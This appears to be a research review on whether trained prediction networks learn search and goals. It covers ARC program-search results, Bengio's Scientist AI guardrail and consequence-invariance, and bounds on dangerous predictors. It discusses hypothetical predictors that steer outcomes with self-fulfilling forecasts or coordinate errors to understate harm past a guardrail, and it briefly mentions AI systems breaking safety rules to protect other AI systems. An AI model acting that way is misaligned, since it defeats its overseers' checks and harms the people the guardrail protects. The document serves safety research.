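
A program with two steps, "turn green" and "shift right", fits this example. So does a three-step program that turns the cells green, shifts them down, and then mirrors the grid across the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The programs give different outputs for a new grid whose only colored cell is in the middle of the top row. The first moves that cell to the top right corner, and the second moves it to the center.

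The likelihood is 1 for a program that reproduces the examples and 0 for any other, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the programs that fit and rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the programming language has 32 operations, so that each step takes five bits, and the prior halves with every bit. The extra step then makes the second program 32 times less probable than the first. If no other program fit, the correct forecast would be 0.97 for the corner and 0.03 for the center.

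The difficulty is finding the programs that fit. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) uses a small language with 34 operations for puzzles like this one. The language allows 45 million sequences of five operations, not counting the choices of what each operation applies to.

### One network trained two ways

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to solve ARC puzzles. Induction proposes programs, checks which ones fit the examples, and runs one of those on the new grid. Transduction predicts the new output without writing a program.

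Both networks started as copies of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. The researchers wrote 100 programs that solve ARC training puzzles and also generate new input grids. Other language models recombined these programs into 100,000 new problems. One copy of Llama learned to output each problem's program, and the other learned to output the missing grid.

The second copy is much like a PFN whose hypotheses are programs. With perfect training, it would learn the posterior predictive distribution, and the first copy would learn the posterior over programs. Averaging the programs' outputs over that posterior would give the same forecasts as the second copy. Li and colleagues therefore expect the two approaches to converge with unlimited training data.

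For each test puzzle, the inductive network proposed 2,048 programs. Ordinary software discarded those that failed on any example and picked an answer at random from the rest. The transductive network wrote its grid cell by cell while keeping the 20 most probable partial grids. A combined system used transduction only when no program fit all the examples. The table shows the share of 400 validation puzzles that each system solved in two tries, for each language model used to describe the training problems.

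| Training problems described by | Induction | Transduction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |
| GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |

These scores are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. In the first row, induction solved about 75 puzzles, transduction 61, and the combined system 106, so both methods solved at most about 30 of the same puzzles. Chance in training doesn't explain the difference, because when the researchers trained many copies from different random starting points, inductive networks tended to solve the same puzzles, and so did transductive ones. Induction was better at counting and at rules that combine several ideas, while transduction was better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

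About 9% of the programs that fit all the examples gave a wrong answer on the new grid, as the program with the diagonal would. Around half of these errors came from puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have corrected them.

The transductive network did not solve most of the puzzles that induction solved by explicitly proposing and checking programs, even though both networks had the same architecture, starting weights and training problems. If training on diverse inference problems reliably produced an internal search over programs, the transductive network should have solved most of them. It also solved dozens of puzzles that induction missed, so it wasn't just doing a weaker version of the same search.

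However, the experiment did not give the two methods equal computation. If a program takes 300 symbols to write, proposing 2,048 programs takes about 600,000 forward passes, while writing a 10 × 10 grid with 20 alternatives takes about 2,200. Search size matters a great deal. In later versions with more training problems, induction solved 38% of the puzzles with 20,000 programs per puzzle but only 14% with a few hundred. Direct prediction solved 32% in the low-budget version.

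### Searching from a first guess

Search doesn't require a programming language. Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, represent a program as a vector *z*. One network, the encoder, guesses a vector from the examples. Another, the decoder, takes the vector and an input grid and produces an output grid. Software then improves the guess by repeated steps of

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + \alpha\,\nabla_z \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, z_k)$$

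where *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the example grids, *p* is the decoder's probability for the correct output, and α is the step size. The weights of both networks stay fixed. This is a limited form of hypothesis search, like the gradient steps that found a coin's bias.

In the simplest test, every task has its own 4 × 4 pattern, and the system has to paste it at a marked place in a grid. The best version solved 8.6% of these tasks from the encoder's guess alone, 44.6% after one search step and 99.5% after 100. When it instead chose the best of 250 random guesses near the encoder's, it solved only 10.2%. On tasks with patterns unlike those in training, the system solved none without search and 88% after 100 steps. A network that predicted the output directly from the examples also solved none of these.

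The encoder performs amortized inference, since training pushes its guess toward the posterior over programs. The gain from search therefore roughly measures what that guess missed. This gain might shrink with more training or larger networks, since the networks in this test had only a million weights. On ARC-AGI-1, search raised the score of a system with 178 million weights from 7.75% to 15.5% on unfamiliar puzzles.

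Another method, test-time fine-tuning, adjusts the network's weights on a puzzle's examples before the network answers. Amortized inference avoids this fresh fitting. Macfarlane and Bonnet describe test-time fine-tuning as a search through programs that the weights encode. It solved less than 2% of their unfamiliar pattern tasks but scored 16% on ARC, about the same as searching for a vector. It raised direct prediction's accuracy from 29% to 39% in Li and colleagues' larger system.

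Ouellette compared fine-tuning with explicit search on rules that combine familiar operations in new ways. The training set had 14 rules, such as flipping the grid, shifting it up, or turning its cells green. One of the seven test rules shifted the grid right and turned its cells green, a combination that never occurred in training.

In the search system, a network proposes several possible next instructions. Software runs each partial program and returns the result to the network, always extending the most probable partial program next. Asked for a rotation by 180 degrees, which was not among the training rules, the system found that a vertical and a horizontal flip have the same effect. Each method had three minutes per puzzle:

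| Method | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Search guided by the network | 80% |
| The same network without search | 10% |
| Fine-tuning a network trained only on the 14 rules | 10% |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained language model, with extra training puzzles | 90% |

The last result doesn't show that fine-tuning can discover new rules. The language model had probably been trained on similar operations earlier, and it solved half the puzzles without fine-tuning. The extra puzzles also included examples of some test rules. For instance, mirroring both grids of a puzzle about shifting right produces one about shifting left, which was a test rule. Ouellette concludes that fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge the network already has.

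The network without search is the most useful comparison for premise 5. It could still run each instruction and use the result to choose the next one, but it always took the most probable option and never went back to try another. On real ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles, it solved 5 of the 18 that the language could express, while the search solved 15. However, the main result was based on only seven test rules, all of them simple.

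### One attempt or thousands

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) tested larger language models that write Python programs. The models had one attempt, 6,000 independent attempts, or 3,000 attempts followed by 3,000 revisions, in which the model saw a failed program and its outputs. The researchers then trained the models on the results of earlier searches and repeated the test. The scores are for the 400 ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles.

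| Model | One attempt | 6,000 attempts | With revisions | With revisions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 1.00% | 5.63% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 1.00% | 12.63% | 19.87% | 42.75% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 1.50% | 12.88% | 25.25% | 44.38% |

Much of the training data came from programs that failed to solve their puzzles. A program that gives the wrong output for one puzzle correctly solves another puzzle with that output, so every attempt yields a valid training example. Pooling the candidate programs from five trained models raised the score to 52%.

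Without this training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts. Search fails if the network never proposes a suitable candidate. Training moves some of the work into the weights, as amortized inference does. The 14-billion-parameter model's first 3,000 proposals solved about 30% of the training puzzles before it learned from earlier searches and about 40% afterward. But the trained models still needed thousands of candidates per puzzle to reach their best scores.

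Models that write out long chains of thought did much better on a single attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.25% and o3-mini 33.00%, compared with 20.75% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the other models. A single attempt by these reasoning models includes thousands of forward passes, so they can consider and reject several rules before writing the program.

### The ARC Prize at the end of 2026

The winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on December 4, Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% and three other teams also passed 85%.

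Some of the strongest systems run their search for programs outside the network. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of a language model independently write and test programs, and a further stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices, including training the model, so search alone doesn't account for it.

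Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this approach further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their system has a language model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the system scored about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where 100% means finishing every level with no more moves than a person needs.

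Other systems rely mainly on long chains of reasoning. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard conditions, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as it grew.

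A third group iterates inside a small network. The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million weights and repeatedly passes its internal state and draft answer through the same layers. According to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), it scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Its design resembles a looped transformer, so it is a natural place to look for learned search. But in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports nearly the same score from a small transformer trained from scratch on the training puzzles and the examples in the test puzzles. This makes it doubtful that recursion accounts for much of the Tiny Recursive Model's score.

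Small systems have also improved on ARC-AGI-2. *ARCANA* (2026) presents a program-writing system with 48 million weights that solves 32.5% of the puzzles. Removing its refinement stage lowers the score by 10.8 percentage points, and removing test-time fine-tuning lowers it by 7.5.

Search can solve some puzzles without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) uses an evolutionary search for programs that compress the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. The search solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it scores 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which again suggests that the two approaches solve different puzzles.

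### Why explicit search helps

Explicit search could help because training fails to produce search in the network, or because a single forward pass is too short to run it. Letting the network take more steps might be enough for learned search to appear in the second case, but not in the first.

The reasoning models' results support the length-based explanation. These models do far better than models that answer immediately, although nobody programs the ideas they consider. So training can produce something that at least resembles proposing and checking rules when the network can write down intermediate results. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6's score are weaker evidence, because they also help the model remember earlier parts of the game.

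A single pass also has little capacity for such a search. The transductive Llama makes many passes because it writes its grid one cell at a time, but between passes it can record only the answer. To compare thousands of programs, it would have to represent and run them in parallel, within the limits on width and depth that apply to parities and graphs.

But Ouellette's network without search had more than one pass. It could write an instruction, see the effect, and continue, yet it still failed on most of the new rules. Saparov and colleagues likewise found that transformers often failed to learn graph search even when they had enough layers for it. Ouellette's network learned only from correct programs, though, so it had no training in abandoning a bad start. A network also trained on failed attempts and recoveries might have learned to search.

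Part of the benefit might come from the programming language rather than the search. A computer runs a program exactly, whereas a transductive network has to both infer the rule and carry it out, which would explain why induction is better at counting. But exact execution can't be the whole explanation, because Ouellette's network without search and the Qwen models with a single attempt also had their programs run exactly, and they solved only 10% and 1 to 2% of their puzzles, respectively.

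A network could also recognize a rule without comparing candidates. Macfarlane and Bonnet cite evidence that language models condense examples into an internal vector that represents the task. Direct predictors could solve many puzzles this way when the rule resembles ones from training, but fail when it combines familiar parts in a new way. The results for transductive networks fit this description fairly well, though nobody has traced the computation behind them.

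The evidence supports premise 5 more as a claim about which methods work than about what a PFN learns. Proposing and checking programs greatly improves accuracy on new combinations of rules, but networks that predict answers directly solve many puzzles with no sign of doing this. The short forward pass probably explains much of the gap on hard puzzles, but the failures of networks with several passes show that the training data matter too.

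A modified version of the experiment by Li and colleagues could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would train the transductive network on the same problems but let it loop or write freely before answering, with as much computation as 2,048 programs take and no external checker. If the single pass was the obstacle, the network should solve the counting and combination puzzles that only induction solved before. An even improvement across all puzzles would suggest better heuristics instead.

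## General inference without goals

According to Premise 6, learned search brings goals. The systems that search for programs or causal graphs generate and reject many candidates, but those candidates are possible explanations of the data. Whether a search pursues a goal depends on what its candidates are and what determines their scores.

### What is searched and what scores it

In the coin example, it was easy to tell hypothesis search, which scores explanations, from goal-directed search, which scores outputs by their effects. The two are harder to tell apart in some other algorithms.

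Belief propagation uses neither candidates nor scores. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) describes its basic step for true-or-false variables. Suppose a proposition starts at even odds, and two independent messages put its probability at 0.8 and 0.7. Those are odds of 4 and 2.33, which multiply to 9.33, a probability of 0.90. Coppola proves that each layer of a transformer with a certain activation function performs one round of such updates on a graph defined by the weights. The theorem holds for any weights, whether or not the network plans. Like the kernel formula, it therefore doesn't show whether training produced a network that plans.

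MCMC does score candidates, but the data are fixed before sampling starts, so no answer it gives can change a score.

Best-first search, which Ouellette's system used to write programs, is a less clear case. Suppose the partial programs A and B have estimated probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The search extends A first. If the best extension of A has a probability of 0.2, the search extends B next. Each step is a choice, and a good choice saves computing time. Abram Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that a clever search is in this sense steering toward the target of finding a good candidate quickly. But the steps affect only the list of programs under consideration.

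| Computation | Candidates | Score | Depends on the output's effects on the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | none | none | no |
| MCMC | hypotheses | prior × likelihood | no |
| Best-first program search | partial programs | estimated probability | no |
| Choosing a self-fulfilling forecast | forecasts | accuracy after release | yes |

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The last row shows how a search for accurate forecasts can become a search for outcomes. Suppose a newspaper publishes a network's forecast of the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the forecast is below 0.5, customers leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.05. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

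A forecast *q* is self-fulfilling if it is still correct once people have reacted to it:

$$q = p(\text{failure} \mid \text{the newspaper publishes } q)$$

Both 0.05 and 0.99 meet this condition. The expected log loss is 0.29 bits for 0.05 and 0.08 bits for 0.99, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict. A network that compared forecasts by their expected loss after publication would therefore output 0.99, and the bank would almost certainly fail. Like hypothesis search, this network would score candidates by accuracy, but the candidates would be outputs, whose accuracy depends on what they cause. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

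PFN training doesn't reward this behavior, because the simulator draws the hidden value before the network answers. Developers would reward it if they tried several versions of a network on real customers and kept the one with the most accurate forecasts. Bengio (2025) rules out such feedback in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He also rules out training in which the network only anticipates how its forecasts would affect its future errors.

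However, training can fail to reward a behavior without penalizing it. If nobody in the simulated data ever reacts to a forecast, a network that would pick 0.99 for the bank could have the same training loss as one that wouldn't.

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues suggests asking the predictor about a simulated world it does not affect. For the bank, the answer would be 0.05. The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues instead lets ordinary software around the predictor choose among self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. Sometimes no forecast is self-fulfilling. If regulators rescue every bank with a high forecast and neglect the others, every forecast proves wrong, and the software can only choose one that comes close.

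### Selection and control

Choosing forecasts by their effects is only one way to steer, and Demski's distinction between selection and control covers the others. In selection, trying one option does not change the rest, whereas each step a controller takes has real consequences and changes what it can do next. Searching over hypotheses to answer one query is selection. A chess program does both, since it selects moves by searching a model of the game and uses them to control an actual game. If the model is wrong, the program can search very well and still play badly.

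A control rule can be as simple as a thermostat's and involve no search. The 2026 safety case describes a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, a predictor announces the probability of a move up, and any announcement from 0.25 to 0.75 becomes the actual probability. The predictor could announce 0.75 when the number is below 10, 0.25 when it is above 10, and 0.5 when it is at 10. In the long run, the number would then spend about 78% of its time within one step of 10. Every announcement would be correct, so no test of accuracy would expose the steering.

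Hubinger and colleagues conceded that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives, and both doubts seem justified. The thermostat rule favors an outcome in the world without searching, which suggests that search isn't necessary. MCMC does search but favors no such outcome, so search doesn't seem to be sufficient either.

In the comments on *Selection vs Control*, one of the 2019 authors explains why they focused on search. Given a very unfamiliar input, a system that searches will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. He has little confidence in this argument. He also says a definition based on behavior would be better, because behavior causes the damage, but he and his coauthors have not found one. Demski replies that a controller with a world model and an explicit target might be simple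 and need little computation, so penalties on computation that discourage search might not discourage such a controller.

Premise 6 therefore fails as a general rule. A network could search for hypotheses without having goals. This is only partly reassuring, because a network could also steer toward particular outcomes without ever searching.

### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues try to rule out both kinds of steering with a property they call consequence-invariance. Take all the ways the world could be, and relabel them so that the past stays the same and every event keeps its prior probability. For example, if a fair coin toss next year will decide which of two towns gets a factory, one relabeling swaps heads and tails and, with them, the towns. Write σ for the relabeling, *x* for the context of a question and *y* for the statement in question. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant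 if, for every such σ,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

A predictor that gave one town a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4 would violate this.

The proof that the exact posterior has the property takes one line. Write *P*₀ for the prior and *D* for the training data. The data lie in the past, so relabeling leaves them alone, and therefore

$$P(\sigma y \mid \sigma x, D) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y \wedge \sigma x \wedge D)}{P_0(\sigma x \wedge D)} = \frac{P_0(y \wedge x \wedge D)}{P_0(x \wedge D)} = P(y \mid x, D)$$

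where ∧ means "and". The middle step holds because the relabeled events have the same prior probabilities as the originals.

The thermostat rule fails the test. Swapping up and down turns 5 into −5, so an invariant predictor that outputs 0.75 at 5 has to output 0.25 at −5, but the rule outputs 0.75 at both. A rule that steers toward zero passes, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they do not analyze. The example also assumes that the prior treats all possible deployed predictors alike. The property does not apply to outcomes that the past already determines.

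The paper requires invariance of the training process rather than of the trained network, because an imperfectly trained network makes lopsided errors. The process must treat a predictor and its relabeled counterpart alike. In practice, nothing in training may reward, rank or select a predictor for what its answers would cause. This rules out choosing between saved versions by their errors after release. Observations made after release may enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. How exactly this practical rule relates to the mathematical definition is still an open question, and the paper says it is difficult to certify from a system's behavior that the definition is met.

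If training and its starting point are both symmetric, a network that steers toward 10 is as likely as one that steers toward −10. Both could still be common, so the safety case needs a separate argument that they are rare.

### How rare dangerous predictors are

That argument concerns a predictor whose answers pass through a guardrail, which is software that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm above a set limit, compared with never answering. To be dangerous, a predictor usually has to underestimate harm many times in a coordinated way.

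They sort predictors into narrow bands by training loss and use two quantities. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, as they are before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can raise the share in any band. Then at every step of training

$$p(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

The theorem follows from a bound on each band. Within a band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most *R* before training, and training multiplies it by at most *C*, so the share afterward is at most *CR*. The average over the bands therefore can't exceed *CR* either. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small.

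They use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to suggest that *R* is small. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

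An appendix gives a geometric version, which treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one direction for each way of being wrong. If 100 of 10,000 directions matter for the harm and the arrow points in a random direction, about 1% of its squared length lies in the harmful directions on average, and the chance that 10% or more does is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. But a network's errors tend to be related, because the same weights produce many answers. If the errors effectively varied in only 100 directions, one of them harmful, the chance of reaching 10% would be about one in 800.

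The case for *C* is that training contains no signal about the effects of the network's answers, so it could raise the dangerous share only by accident, if something the optimizer responds to, such as the steepness of the loss, happened to correlate with danger. This is plausible for a well-designed objective, but nobody has measured it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result covers only goals that arise within the predictor. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, or groups of interacting predictors. The paper also uses the exact posterior to judge harm, and that posterior may miss hazards that the data don't reveal.

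Another assumption is that the guardrail would be adequate even with a perfect predictor. Many small increases in risk could add up. If the probability of harm starts at one in a million and each of 1,000 releases adds 0.01 to its log-odds, the probability rises to about 2%, although each increase looks negligible.

A fallback argument does not depend on *C* being small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior and inherits its safety, provided the guardrail is adequate, but no real network reaches that limit.

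### One short rule behind many errors

Simplicity bias is the most serious problem for the sparsity argument. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends on the 10,000 errors being independent, but one rule could produce them all, for example "report a low risk whenever this chatbot is involved". If adding the rule to an otherwise honest predictor takes 50 bits, and random weights favor functions with short descriptions, its share is closer to 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. That share is still tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the number of users grows.

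Bengio's talk uses Go to make the same kind of count. If about one move in 100 is good and a win takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The probability of winning 1,000 such games is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a Go program that searches for good moves doesn't get longer when it plays more games. If it took 20,000 bits, random bits would produce it with probability 10⁻⁶⁰²¹. Counting behaviors therefore underestimates the probability of the kind of system premise 6 is about, a compact procedure that finds the right action in each new situation.

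The theorem compares predictors with about the same loss, so a dangerous predictor's share depends on how long its description is compared with those of its safe rivals. It doesn't depend on the number of coordinated errors. Suppose one safe and one dangerous predictor dominate a band. If the dangerous one's description is 30 bits longer, its share is about one in a billion. Its share is 11% if the description is three bits longer, and 99.9% if it is ten bits shorter.

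The appendix to the safety case includes a term for this problem, which Bengio and colleagues call initialization distortion. It measures how much more often random weights produce dangerous predictors than a neutral count would suggest. The 10,000 independent errors correspond to about 66,439 bits of rarity, and a 50-bit rule would reduce that to 50 bits. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss. The formal bound therefore allows for the objection but doesn't show that the distortion is small.

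They do give reasons to hope so. Networks often start with predictions close to 0.5, far from the low estimates of harm that a dangerous predictor would have to give. This helps less once the loss is low, because an accurate predictor must give low estimates for the many harmless actions. They also require that training include many questions about harm, so a crude rule that understates risk everywhere would raise the loss and contradict the predictor's answers to related questions.

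A narrow rule could avoid most of that penalty. Suppose 1% of training questions concern harm, and the rule changes the answer from 0.3 to 0.01 on one in a million of those. The extra loss averages about 0.00000001 bits per training question. Singling out those questions lengthens the rule by perhaps only 20 bits. Christiano's argument about minimal circuits helps somewhat, since the predictor is shorter without the rule. But the difference is only a few dozen bits, which gives far less protection than the headline figure.

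### Replies to objections

An older worry is that almost any persistent goal gives a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and that accurate prediction could be such a goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that training is consequence-invariant and that the system has no memory between queries. This is a good answer to the claim that training would reward such a goal, but it doesn't rule out the goal arising as a by-product.

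They reply to the concern about by-products that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because harm requires the same rare, coordinated pattern whether the errors come from an inner optimizer or ordinary inaccuracy. But the source affects how rare that pattern is. Independent inaccuracies would almost never form it, while a single inner optimizer would routinely produce coordinated errors.

A network's answers may not reflect what it internally represents as true. To address this, the proposed design adds a second component, the Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements in plain language, and the predictor assigns each one a probability. A chain of reasoning that leads to a false reassurance should then contain a step with an inconsistent probability, which training penalizes. The paper presents this as only a partial solution, because some internal representations may have no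 equivalent in words.

Another objection is that no real system can compute the exact posterior. The reply is that approximation errors call for wider safety margins and more refusals to answer, but do not by themselves create a reward for steering the world. This seems right if the errors are independent.

### Acting without an agent inside

Even a safe predictor might lose out to systems that run experiments, look things up and adapt. According to an appendix on capability without goal-directedness, the whole system can do these things while the predictor remains passive. Ordinary code or people would follow written rules to decide what to look up or try, and the predictor would receive the results only as further information to condition on. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar division of labor and recommends adding partly independent checks instead of relying on the predictor alone.

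The design in the appendix also allows a learned component to choose which tools to use, as long as its success is measured by reduced prediction error and not by some effect on the world. This component does goal-directed search by the test above, because its candidates are actions scored by their consequences. Its goal is narrow and a database query is usually harmless, but it could also reduce error by running an experiment or paying for more computing time. According to the appendix, training the predictor itself on the results of its own interactions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude.

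*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. This prediction is more plausible for the complete system than for a predictor that only answers questions about fixed data.

### Models of people

On the opposing side, Hubinger and colleagues argue that reasoning about people involves reasoning about optimization, because people often act as optimizers. A network that can do this could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. Predicting a person's decision might even require running something like human judgment, including motives. The argument also applies to tasks that aren't explicitly about people, since people wrote most of the text that language models learn from.

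Suppose a network has to predict a chess player's next move, and three moves are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the player. The network could compute these values by looking ahead and predict that better moves are more likely, with probabilities of, say, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This calculation is goal-directed search in the strict sense, since it scores candidate actions by their consequences. But the goal is the player's, and the network uses the result as part of a hypothesis about what the player will do. Its output is a probability for each of the three moves.

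For the network to have a goal of its own, the same machinery would have to use the network's possible outputs as its candidates, and the result would have to determine which output the network gives. Training on fixed data does not reward that connection. Bengio and colleagues argue on similar grounds in a 2025 proposal that a scientific model of agents does not have to be an agent.

However, reuse strengthens the simplicity objection. If a planner takes 5,000 bits and connecting it to the network's outputs takes 50, a goal-directed network is 5,050 bits longer than an honest one that needs no planner. If the honest network already needs the planner to predict people, the difference is only 50 bits. A predictor trained on coins or soil chemistry would have no planner to reuse, but one trained on human affairs might.

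*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* discusses a bolder version, in which the best predictor is likely to choose its outputs by their consequences, because systems that do so are general in a way that heuristics are not. A commenter objects that developers normally fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate, rather than asking an existing agent to predict. The bolder version also conflates two kinds of generality, since Gaussian elimination and MCMC produce answers for every dataset in their families without choosing them by their consequences.

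Bengio and colleagues try to limit the influence of human motives by changing the training data. Their dataset would record most text in the form "this person wrote X" and treat the truth of X as a separate hypothesis. The predictor would then learn to explain human statements instead of continuing them. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation of human drives may account for some misbehavior in current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems, so removing imitation could help a good deal. But explaining why someone wrote a sentence often requires a theory of that person's aims. The design therefore reduces the pressure to imitate agents but not the need to model them, which it may even increase.

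### Disagreements that experiments could settle

This dispute is partly about words, such as whether to call MCMC an optimizer. It also involves values, since someone has to decide which harms the guardrail covers and how much risk is acceptable, but much of the rest is empirical.

For example, Bengio and colleagues propose estimating the share of dangerous predictors by training many networks from different random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would only limit how common they could be. If none of 3,000 networks were dangerous, the true share could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Using small networks and a harmless stand-in for danger, such as steering the number toward 10, would make large samples practical.

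Researchers could measure the effect of training in the same networks. They would compare networks with equal loss and check whether quantities that guide the optimizer, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, predict which ones show the unwanted behavior. If they do, training might accidentally favor networks that show it, and *C* could be large.

The argument about reusing planners can also be tested. Researchers could train one set of predictors on data about people pursuing goals, and another on physical processes that are equally hard to predict. They would then test both sets on situations where the evidence stays the same but the forecast has different effects, as in the bank example. It would support the argument if the first set shifted its forecasts toward particular outcomes more often than the second. To trace the cause, researchers could change the value a network internally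 assigns to a possible outcome. If the network only models other people's goals, this should change its predictions of what those people do. If it also changed which of several self-fulfilling forecasts the network gave, the planner would be helping to choose the network's own outputs.
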